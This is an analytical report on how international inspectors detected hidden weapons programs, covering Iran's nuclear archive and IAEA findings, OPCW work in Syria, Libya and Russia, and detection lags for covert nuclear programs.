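The deal also settled the old questions about weapons work for a time. In December 2015 the IAEA assessed that this work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The Board then closed its consideration of the matter.

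Israeli agents reopened the case by stealing part of Iran's nuclear archive. According to FDD, Iran had collected its nuclear weapons records from around the country after the 2015 nuclear deal and put them in an ordinary-looking warehouse in Tehran, without round-the-clock guards, to avoid attracting attention. Israel learned of the plan and began tracking the files in early 2016. On the night of 31 January 2018, its agents broke in and spent six and a half hours cutting open safes. They took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, which Israeli officials believe was between a fifth and a half of the archive.

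Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the raid that April. American and British intelligence officials judged the files to be genuine. The files included minutes of Iranian officials' meetings, descriptions of facilities unknown to the IAEA, and plans to produce five warheads. Some folders recorded the false stories that Iranian officials had told inspectors, so that they would keep their accounts consistent at later inspections.

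Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center who studied the material concluded that the IAEA's 2015 assessment was wrong and that Iran had made considerable progress on nearly every part of a weapon. The agency had interviewed officials and read leaked documents for over a decade and still underestimated how far the program had gone.

The archive is less clear about the years after 2003. FDD argues that it contradicts the American judgment that Iran had stopped its weapons program. In a 2003 memo, one official wrote that staff numbers would not fall when the program split into open and secret parts. The memo is strong evidence of what Iranian officials intended then, but weaker evidence of what they did later. Albright and colleagues also believe that smaller, better disguised efforts continued. The IAEA still dates the organized program to the early 2000s and earlier.

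### Uranium traces at undeclared sites

In September 2018 Netanyahu said at the UN General Assembly that Iran was storing nuclear equipment and material in a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Iran had begun emptying the warehouse that summer. Inspectors entered in 2019 and found uranium particles that came from human processing rather than from soil.

The agency asked about three more places, based on the archive and other information. Iran refused access to two of them for months. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and in August Iran agreed to let the inspectors in. The dates below come from Albright and colleagues.

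| Site | Suspected past use | When Iran cleared it | When inspectors entered | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Weapons research and headquarters | Late 2003 to early 2004 | 2004 | Nothing left to sample |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium | 2004 | 2020 | Processed uranium |
| Marivan | Explosives testing | 2019 to 2021 | 2020 | Processed uranium |
| Turquzabad | Storage of equipment and material from earlier sites | 2018 to 2019 | 2019 | Processed uranium |

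Inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin 16 years after Iran had cleared the site. This is an impressive result for environmental sampling, but particles can show only that uranium was once present, not how much there was or where it went. The IAEA believed that Iran had moved equipment and perhaps material from Varamin to Turquzabad, kept it there from 2009 to 2018, and then taken it to an unknown location.

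Turquzabad also shows a limit of the 2015 deal. The warehouse stood in the capital for more than two years without inspectors knowing about it, even though they had their widest access ever in Iran. The deal's monitoring was designed to catch new production, and old equipment in a shipping container produces nothing it could have measured.

At Marivan, inspectors visited the outdoor test area but could not get into its control bunker, which Iran later demolished. Iran had already torn down nearby buildings after the agency asked to visit in 2019. Iran said scavengers looking for scrap metal had done this, and that the bunker had belonged to a depot for disposing of old munitions.

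Iran said that a company had extracted sodium sulfate at Varamin until 2004. Inspectors found no trace of the chemical there. Iran replied that this did not prove the company had never worked at the site. That is true, but it does not explain the uranium.

### The May 2025 report

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full account of these questions. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). The agency concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared "structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s and sometimes used undeclared material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025).

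Part of the evidence against Iran came from the IAEA's own accounting. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran produced uranium metal without declaring it, and some of the uranium was still unaccounted for. The IAEA could not tell whether Iran had used the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards.

The agency had also obtained what Albright and colleagues call conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits. Iranian officials could therefore have prepared their answers. Iran called the accusation slander and said the agency had offered no proof.

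The IAEA found no credible sign that Iran was running an undeclared structured program in 2025. Iran emphasized this in its official reply, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). Iran also said that it rejected nuclear weapons on religious grounds, that it had declared all its nuclear material, and that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 percent. The treaty does indeed set no limit on enrichment, but no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level, and Iran had little convincing civilian use for so much of it.

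### Did the IAEA rely too much on Israel?

Iran mainly objected to the agency's sources. It said the assessments of the four sites came entirely from documents supplied by Israel, which has not joined the NPT, has killed Iranian nuclear scientists and has sabotaged Iranian facilities. It also said the Board had closed these matters in 2015, and that the agency had added several new claims to the report without first asking Iran about them. A longtime IAEA safeguards staff member who writes the blog Soldier of the Pen (2025) thought the charge of political bias was unjustified but that some of Iran's points "ring true".

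The complaint is strongest for Marivan, where the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out explosive tests related to nuclear weapons in 2003. Iran says this conclusion relies on photographs of doubtful authenticity from its worst enemy. Inspectors could not fully check it on the ground, largely because Iran had demolished the buildings. Such material can be false, as the forged Niger documents of 2002 were, but IAEA staff exposed those forgeries.

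The complaint is much weaker for the uranium. Israel told inspectors where to look, but the inspectors collected the particles themselves. Iran suggests that saboteurs planted them at Turquzabad and Varamin. But the agency linked particles at Turquzabad to uranium from Iran's own laboratory, so saboteurs would have needed that uranium or a close match. Iran disputes the link and says it never saw the evidence. It has offered clues to sabotage but no documented account of how anyone did it.

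The 2015 resolution does not settle the argument either, because the Board adopted it before anyone outside Iran had sampled Varamin, Marivan or Turquzabad. Samples from those sites later gave inspectors new evidence, which a state can fairly expect them to have before they repeat old accusations.

### The Board's finding

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Neither finding required the Board to decide whether Israel's documents were authentic.

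The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, the German broadcaster DW reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and did so only in September 2026.

Iran responded by announcing that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at Fordow. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Inspectors had planned to visit the new site, at Isfahan, that day but had to cancel, according to the Associated Press. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the site was.

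## How have chemical weapons inspectors fared against states that cheat?

Chemical weapons inspectors have an uneven record, much like the IAEA inspectors in Iran, who could measure declared uranium closely but learned of most hidden sites from others. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) declared. But Libya and Syria left weapons out of their declarations, and inspectors found those weapons only after the governments that hid them had fallen. Russia very probably kept a nerve agent program that it never declared and that no inspector has seen.

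### The declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of it. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed the last of these weapons at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

Inspection is fairly simple once a state has decided to disarm. The state lists its weapons and where it keeps them. Inspectors compare the list with what is in the bunkers, then monitor the destruction plants. Destruction took decades because destroying nerve agents safely is slow and expensive, and both main owners missed even an extended deadline of 2012.

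The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has led to the verified destruction of more weapons of mass destruction than any other treaty. But this is weak evidence that inspectors can catch states that cheat, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990, before the CWC existed, to destroy most of these aging weapons.

### What Syria declared in 2013

Syria had chemical weapons for decades without joining the CWC. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, an ally of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, then agreed with the United States on a plan for Syria to give up its weapons, and Syria joined the treaty on 14 September. Notte, who has studied Russian policy in the Middle East, describes how the two powers cooperated on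 removing the weapons before their relations at the OPCW broke down.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This was a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to *Syria's CW declaration*, a post on the chemical disarmament blog The Trench. The large figure made the declaration look honest. But it also showed that other governments had not known how much Syria had, so they could hardly tell whether it had listed everything.

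Ships carried the last of the declared chemicals out of Syria in June 2014, during the civil war, and other countries destroyed them. Syria also had to destroy 27 declared production facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage?* reports that inspectors did not reach the last two, outside Aleppo and Damascus, until security improved in November 2017. They later verified that all 27 had been destroyed.

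Whatever Assad held back, the removal still did a lot of good, because it deprived his army of a very large quantity of nerve agent ingredients and kept them from armed groups, such as Islamic State, that might have captured them.

### The gaps in the declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a declaration assessment team to check whether Syria had declared its entire chemical weapons program. The team took samples, interviewed Syrian officials and compared their answers with documents. By early 2015 the samples had shown traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a military research site where Syria had declared neither. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times in the following years, but its explanations kept raising new questions.

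The assessment team and its successor have reported 26 outstanding issues since 2014. Syria had resolved seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

Like the IAEA in North Korea in 1992, the inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was false, but they could not find what was missing without help from the government that had hidden it. Assad's government was slow to help. In 2021 the OPCW proposed talks in Damascus for May. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria did not reply until August, suggested October, and then refused a visa to one inspector who had worked there repeatedly over seven years. The OPCW did not send the team because it would not let Syria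 choose its inspectors.

### Naming the attackers

Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after the declared stockpile was gone. They dropped chlorine cylinders from helicopters. Syria did not have to declare ordinary chlorine because it has many peaceful uses. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. If the team was right, Syria had either made more sarin or kept some of its old sarin or the ingredients.

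Russia vetoed an extension of the joint team's mandate in November 2017. The OPCW could still say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. This frustrated many governments, according to the defense policy website War on the Rocks. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russia's objections, to let it name those responsible.

In its first report, published in 2020, the new investigation team concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Latamneh in March 2017. In later reports, it blamed the air force for chlorine attacks at Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) published a fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Syria would not let the team into the country while Assad was in power, so the investigators relied on witnesses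 and on samples and munition fragments that others had collected.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Latamneh, to declare any others it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights and its right to sit on the Executive Council. They had never suspended a member's voting rights before. This was a very light penalty for a government that had survived years of sanctions and civil war. The UN Security Council could have imposed heavier penalties, but Russia had a veto.

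### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel quickly bombed what its foreign minister called "residual chemical weapons capabilities" to keep them from the new rulers. The strikes may also have destroyed evidence of what Syria had hidden.

OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, with the new government's support. Assad's government had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved, and by May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20. At one, they found a chemical warfare agent in decaying, buried barrels. At another, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave the country on 17 March 2026 because of the war the United States and Israel had begun against Iran,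 but they returned that spring.

The main discovery came in May, when a team found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central regions. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted more than 70 munitions. Its director, Abdulghany, calls the 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud" in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026), and writes that the team also found ingredients for sarin and a chemical additive that ties government forces to the attacks at Ghouta and Latamneh.

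Syria's new government amended the declaration in June. It added a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and the munitions, which were empty, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed there since 2014.

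In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Syria had not yet completed the measures demanded in 2020, but the members had decided in November 2025 that the Council could take Syria's progress into account. According to Syria's state news agency, in early November 2026 another OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

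These finds strongly support the OPCW's suspicions about the old declaration. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the organization had "long ago compromised itself", and in September Russia blamed it for dragging out the Syrian case. That complaint is hard to defend, because as soon as a government helped them look, inspectors found the kind of weapons they had said might be missing.

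But nobody yet knows how much Assad kept. Most of what has been found is empty munitions and equipment, so the rest of the chemicals may have been used, destroyed, bombed or stolen. France has warned that the find is "only just beginning" to show how large the hidden program was. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that Syria can ever produce a completely accurate declaration. Iraq had the same trouble accounting for its old stocks.

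How long detection took depends on what counts as detection. Inspectors seriously doubted Syria's declaration within months and found physical traces of undeclared work in about a year. They needed more than twelve years, and a new government in Damascus, to find the hidden munitions.

### Russia and the Novichok poisonings

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than any other country. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed them all. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived. In July 2018 a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself with the same poison from a discarded perfume bottle.

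British scientists identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Outsiders knew about these agents because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program, exposed it in the Russian press in 1992. The authorities jailed him for it. Russia did not declare any Novichok program when it joined the CWC in 1997.

The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British identification and found that the agent was very pure. The OPCW did not say where it came from, because Britain had asked only for help in identifying it. Russia denied any involvement, said it had no such program, and suggested that Britain or another Western country had made the poison. Scientists elsewhere had studied these agents, so chemistry alone could not prove where this one was made. Britain also relied on police work, which traced two Russian military intelligence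 officers to Salisbury. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorized the attack.

In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition leader, collapsed on a flight from Siberia. He was flown to Berlin for treatment, and OPCW laboratories found a Novichok-type agent in his blood and urine. Russia said its own doctors had found no poison. It invited the OPCW to send experts, but they never went because of conditions Russia set, according to the Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*.

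The agent in Navalny's samples also exposed a gap in the CWC's schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare. Members had added several Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019, but not this closely related one. Using it as a poison was still illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended to harm people. But states mainly report the listed chemicals, and inspectors mainly check those.

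The 2017 certificate was accurate, but it covered only the stocks Russia had declared. The poisonings are strong evidence that Russia kept the ability to make nerve agents for assassinations, which would be a serious breach. They are much weaker evidence of a military stockpile, since each attack needed only a tiny amount. The CWC also lets members make small quantities of nerve agents for defensive research, so even finding a Novichok in a Russian laboratory would not have proved a violation.

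Western governments expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions after the poisonings. Russia has also lost influence at the OPCW, mostly since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In November 2026 it received only 46 votes and failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). None of this has led Russia to open a laboratory to inspectors or admit to a Novichok program.

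### Libya's leftover shells

Libya joined the CWC in early 2004, weeks after renouncing its nuclear program. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a much larger quantity of precursor chemicals and more than 3,500 unfilled bombs. Inspectors watched it crush the bombs that spring and visited regularly over the next several years.

Inspectors did not know that Muammar Qadhafi's government in Libya had left some chemical weapons out of its declaration. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities declared another small stock of mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells filled with it. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. The shells had gone undetected for almost eight years in a country that many governments regarded as a model of disarmament.

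The hidden stock was small compared with the declared one, and Qadhafi did not use it in the war that ended his rule. He may have kept it as a reserve in case relations with the West worsened, or his secretive government may have lost track of it.

Libya had destroyed its mustard agent by early 2014, but fighting delayed the disposal of its remaining chemical weapons ingredients. In 2016 ships took most of them to Germany, and the OPCW (2017) reported that inspectors had remotely verified that the contents of one tank left in Libya had been destroyed.

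### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

The Chemical Weapons Convention created challenge inspections, which the accused state may not refuse, to investigate suspected violations. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

A state that requests an inspection has a good deal to lose. It has to name a site, which may reveal what its intelligence services know and how they learned it. If the tip is out of date, inspectors will find nothing, and the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The accused state can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside the site, and can shield equipment it says is unrelated to chemical weapons. A small stock is much easier to move in that time than a factory.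 Some governments also fear that a rival would respond by requesting an inspection of one of their sensitive military or commercial sites.

Members can also take milder steps first, such as consultations or a formal request for clarification, as The Trench pointed out after the Salisbury attack. In October 2021, 45 countries used this process to question Russia about Navalny's poisoning. Russia replied with questions of its own and admitted nothing.

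*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the Douma attack in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have been lawful and would have put Syria in the wrong if it refused. But one of the buildings they bombed belonged to a research center at Barzah, near Damascus, that OPCW inspectors had visited twice in 2017 without seeing any prohibited activity. Another visit might well have produced the same result. Inspectors had also been visiting Syria since 2013 under special decisions of the OPCW and the Security Council. Their main difficulty was that Syria lied to them and withheld documents, and a challenge inspection would not have changed that.

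Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, urged CWC members to set a precedent for challenge inspections. The longer they wait, the more a request looks like an extraordinary accusation, which has also been a problem for the IAEA's special inspections. Routine practice exercises might have made challenge requests seem less hostile, as the Additional Protocol did for IAEA visits.

The unused power may still deter some cheating, because no government can be sure that a rival will never use it. This effect is hard to test, but the power did not deter Libya or Syria.

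### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of its three official depositaries, but at about the same time was starting one of the largest secret weapons programs in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that also made vaccines and medicines. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

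In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. No outsiders had the right to inspect the site. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, showed that nearly all the victims had been downwind of the plant on the same day.

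Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts denied everything. One of those hosts, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States the next year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Russia then agreed to let British and American teams visit its facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and the teams never saw the main military laboratories.

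Detection took about 15 years, despite the Sverdlovsk deaths. Inspectors might have shortened that by visiting Biopreparat's plants, but Iraq hid its biological program from inspectors for nearly four years after the Gulf War. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought the system would not catch cheats and would expose American commercial and defense secrets. Governments have not agreed on a replacement.

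### Are small programs harder to find?

Small programs give inspectors less to look for. A laboratory that makes a few grams of nerve agent needs little equipment and few staff, and the building can look ordinary in satellite images. Chlorine weapons are even harder to detect, because a country can buy chlorine openly and violates the ban only when it puts the gas in a bomb. Outsiders learned of most of these weapons when somebody used them. Libya never used the shells it hid, and they stayed secret until its government fell.

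The Soviet biological program was enormous, yet it escaped firm detection longer than Libya's chemical shells did. Satellites could photograph its buildings but could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons. A plausible civilian purpose and the lack of any right to inspect protected the program more than small size could have. Its size did create a different risk, because any of its tens of thousands of staff might talk, but the program ran for about 15 years before one of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed it.

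Missing a small program also matters less for some weapons than for others. An army needs tonnes of chemical agent to affect a large battle, so inspectors who remove most of a stockpile remove most of the military danger, even if enough remains for a massacre or an assassination. But eight kilograms of hidden plutonium could be enough for a nuclear bomb, and even a very small hidden stock of a biological weapon could be dangerous, because its owner can grow more.

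## Taken together, how often and how soon were covert programs found?

Covert nuclear programs are easier to compare than chemical or biological ones, because nearly all the nuclear programs needed large plants to make uranium or plutonium for bombs. How soon outsiders found them depends on what counts as finding a program. An intelligence agency may suspect a government for years before it can identify a facility, and inspectors may need several more years to work out what happened there.

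The table below includes South Africa, which built bombs and then dismantled them, and Syria, which was building a secret reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. North Korea appears twice because its plutonium and enrichment programs were discovered in different ways. "Suspicion" means suspicion of hidden nuclear work, not just of a government's ambitions. The figures in brackets are the years since the hidden work began, and several start dates are approximate.

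| Program | Start of hidden work | First outside suspicion | First proof by inspectors | Decisive clue | Stage reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1974 | 1977 (3) | 1993 (19) | The government's own announcement | Six bombs and an unfinished seventh | Dismantled voluntarily |
| Iraq | About 1981 | Late 1980s (about 7) | 1991 (10) | Searches after its defeat, guided by intelligence and defectors | Trial enrichment machines | Ended by war and UN inspectors |
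| Libya | 1984 | 2000 (16) | 2003 (19) | Informants in the Khan network | Centrifuge parts and bomb drawings | Given up in a deal |
| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | By 1992 (up to 7) | 2003 (18) | Satellite images and purchasing records | Pilot plant almost ready | Continued under inspection |
| North Korea, plutonium | About 1990 | By 1990 (0) | 1992 (2) | IAEA samples | Undeclared plutonium | Frozen in 1994, bomb test in 2006 |
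| North Korea, enrichment | Mid- to late 1990s | By 1999 (up to 4) | Never | Reports of Khan's sales, then a tour for US scientists in 2010 | Large working plants | Still growing |
| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | About 2006 (5) | 2011, as "very likely" (10) | National intelligence | Reactor almost finished | Bombed in 2007 |

Across the seven programs, the median lag was about five years to the first suspicion and 18 years to proof by inspectors. Excluding North Korea's enrichment program because inspectors never proved it would lower the second figure to 14 years, but only by dropping the system's worst result.

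The choice of starting date matters almost as much. Libya began undeclared work in 1984 but did not return to Khan's network until 1995. Iran started its enrichment program in 1985 and imported undeclared uranium in 1991. North Korea made its false declaration in May 1992, two months before inspectors noticed contradictions. If we count from 1995 for Libya, 1991 for Iran and 1992 for North Korea, the median lag to proof falls from 18 years to ten.

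The most useful date for a government deciding whether to act is probably when an outsider first has firm knowledge of a particular site or purchase. In Iran this came about 16 years into the program, when US agencies identified Natanz and Arak. In February 1992 the IAEA had made its first visit to Iran to look into suspicions of undeclared work, so outsiders had suspicions for nearly ten years without knowing where to look.

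IAEA inspectors found the decisive clue in only one of the seven cases, North Korea's plutonium. They were much more important in establishing what a government had done after others told them where to look.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa did not join the NPT until 1991, so building a bomb broke no promise to the IAEA. Under older, more limited agreements, inspectors regularly visited a research reactor, a laboratory complex and a nuclear power station, and never found weapons work there. South Africa made the uranium for its bombs in an enrichment plant that it did not have to declare.

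South Africa's government authorized its nuclear weapons program in 1974, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020). By 1977 its scientists had dug two test shafts and built a device that was complete except for its highly enriched uranium. They planned to use the device to rehearse an underground nuclear test, but a satellite detected the preparations and the government called off the rehearsal.

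Exposure embarrassed the South African government but did not end its weapons program. In 1979 the scientists had a device with highly enriched uranium, and the government put Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, in charge. Armscor built a new weapons plant inside a vehicle testing center, but a serious safety defect kept it from delivering any usable weapons between 1982 and 1988. Armscor completed most of the usable bombs in 1988 and 1989, as South Africa's war in Angola was ending and the government was losing interest in them.

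People still disagree about how secret South Africa's nuclear weapons program was. MIT News says the world was largely surprised when President F. W. de Klerk announced the program in March 1993. But the foreword to Kelley's study says that most analysts, inside and outside government, had assumed in the 1980s that it existed. Pabian, in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, calls it "extremely covert, albeit highly-suspected", which seems right. The United States had suspected a weapons program for years, and in 1981 South Africa's foreign minister hinted to American leaders that his country's nuclear capacities were growing. But US officials had little concrete information about what was happening in South Africa's plants.

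### What the IAEA could reconstruct afterward

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its safeguards agreement did not require it to explain what the uranium had been for, and it kept the bombs secret for another 20 months. While the bombs were still secret, the IAEA reported in 1992 that South Africa had let its team into every location the team asked to see, including decommissioned facilities. A government can therefore cooperate fully on its nuclear material and still conceal a weapons program.

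Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector, recalled in an account published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, that the agency had learned from Iraq and North Korea that it must also check whether declarations were complete. South Africa had already melted the uranium from its bombs into ingots and put them in a safe by the time he and his colleagues arrived.

After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA also had to check whether South Africa had told the truth about the weapons. Kelley was the only IAEA employee cleared to examine their design. The work took about 30 person-days in the field, while his colleagues spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium. The South Africans had kept manufacturing records for each device, and as far as Kelley could tell, everything they declared about the weapons was true.

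But Kelley never saw an intact bomb. South Africa had also destroyed most of its other technical records before the visits. It had ruled out in advance any questions about the military delivery systems and any investigation of the foreign suppliers who had helped the program while the country was under sanctions. Kelley considers these limits reasonable, and they did not prevent him from confirming that the weapons were gone. But they kept inspectors from learning things that might have helped catch other buyers. Kelley thinks South African work on magnets suitable for centrifuges may have benefited the Khan network.

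The IAEA finished checking South Africa's initial declaration in 1995, kept special watch over former weapons sites until 2004, and did not reach its broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010. It was still measuring some uranium waste in 2012. The agency lost most of its day-to-day records of the 1993 visits. Staff found some of the missing files in 2008, but a clerk shredded them the next year. The IAEA therefore has little detailed guidance for inspectors who might have to do the same job elsewhere.

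### How often did hiding work?

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) distinguishes four ways that states pursue nuclear weapons. Some sprint for a bomb openly. Others hedge by acquiring the technology but stopping short of a weapon. A few use sheltered pursuit, working under the protection of a major power. The rest hide their programs and accept slower progress as a result.

In a later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang counted at least 29 countries that had made some nuclear effort, according to MIT News. Of these, 19 tried to build bombs and ten succeeded. A review with the same title (Switzer, 2024) reports that ten states tried to build a bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded.

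That is a success rate of 10 percent, but the figure depends on how Narang classifies North Korea. He counts it as a sheltered state because China protected it, although North Korea also hid plutonium and an enrichment program from inspectors. If we count it as a hider, the rate rises to two in 11, or about 18 percent. Israel and Pakistan, the other sheltered states, also kept much of their work secret, and adding them makes the rate four in 13, or about 31 percent. Narang argues that the United States or China could have stopped the three sheltered programs but chose not to.

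Switzer thinks Narang presents his theory as more rigorous than it is, and calls it a rule of thumb rather than a testable statistical model. The categories are also somewhat circular. It is hard to be sure that a state has a protector willing to tolerate its bomb until the state has built one, so a researcher who knows how each program ended may find it easier to sort the successes from the failures.

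Baker's narrower claim is that, among states that pursued weapons after joining the NPT, every hidden program was discovered by outsiders or abandoned by the government before it produced a weapon. One count that Baker cites lists seven such states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. Ordinary safeguards, however, missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, as well as Yugoslavia's research and South Korea's foreign purchases.

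North Korea fits the wording of that claim. The IAEA found signs of hidden plutonium in 1992, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after leaving the treaty. But US intelligence judged in the mid-1990s that North Korea had already made one or possibly two bombs. If that unconfirmed judgment was right, North Korea became a nuclear power while it was still a member. In either case, inspectors caught North Korea before it had a bomb, but this did not prevent it from building one.

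No NPT member is known to have built a bomb before outsiders found evidence of its program. That claim excludes South Africa, which built its bombs before joining the treaty, and its case shows why the claim should not be extended to every covert program. Other governments suspected South Africa two years before it had a device with highly enriched uranium, but inspectors had no proof until the bombs were gone. The record therefore does not show that discovery usually comes in time to stop a program.

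### How accurate were the estimates?

A government that has found a program also needs to know how advanced it is. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, compared US intelligence estimates of 16 suspected weapons programs, from Germany's in the 1940s to Iraq's in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery found that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. He thought many of the errors occurred because existing policy influenced the analysis.

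He also found that secret foreign help was often less useful than analysts assumed. Countries such as Libya and Iraq received a great deal of it and still failed to build a bomb. Analysts could therefore know what a country had bought and still expect one much too soon, as they did with Libya.

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, describes how the United States overestimated some programs and underestimated others. The best-known underestimate is of the Soviet program. In August 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that same month.

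North Korea shows how hard it can be to judge the accuracy of such estimates. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American warnings that the country had a developed enrichment program, because buying centrifuges did not prove that it had one. That November, North Korean officials showed Hecker a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. The visit made North Korea a much less convincing example of exaggeration, though it did not prove that the warnings of 2002 were accurate when analysts made them.

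Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, found a better record on a different question, how accurately the US judged whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Miller collected close to 200 US assessments made between 1957 and 1966, and almost 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies had learned from their early failures.

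These findings are compatible because analysts can be right that a country wants a bomb but wrong about how soon it will have one. Miller's sample ends before the NPT existed, so it includes no governments that accepted the treaty's inspections while trying to deceive the inspectors. The sample is good evidence that analysts can learn, but much weaker evidence that they can find a hidden enrichment plant.

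### What is missing from the record

These counts leave out programs that nobody ever found, but Baker gives two reasons to think there are few. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and both require other countries to know about the weapons. New leaders also often reveal what their predecessors did, as happened in South Africa.

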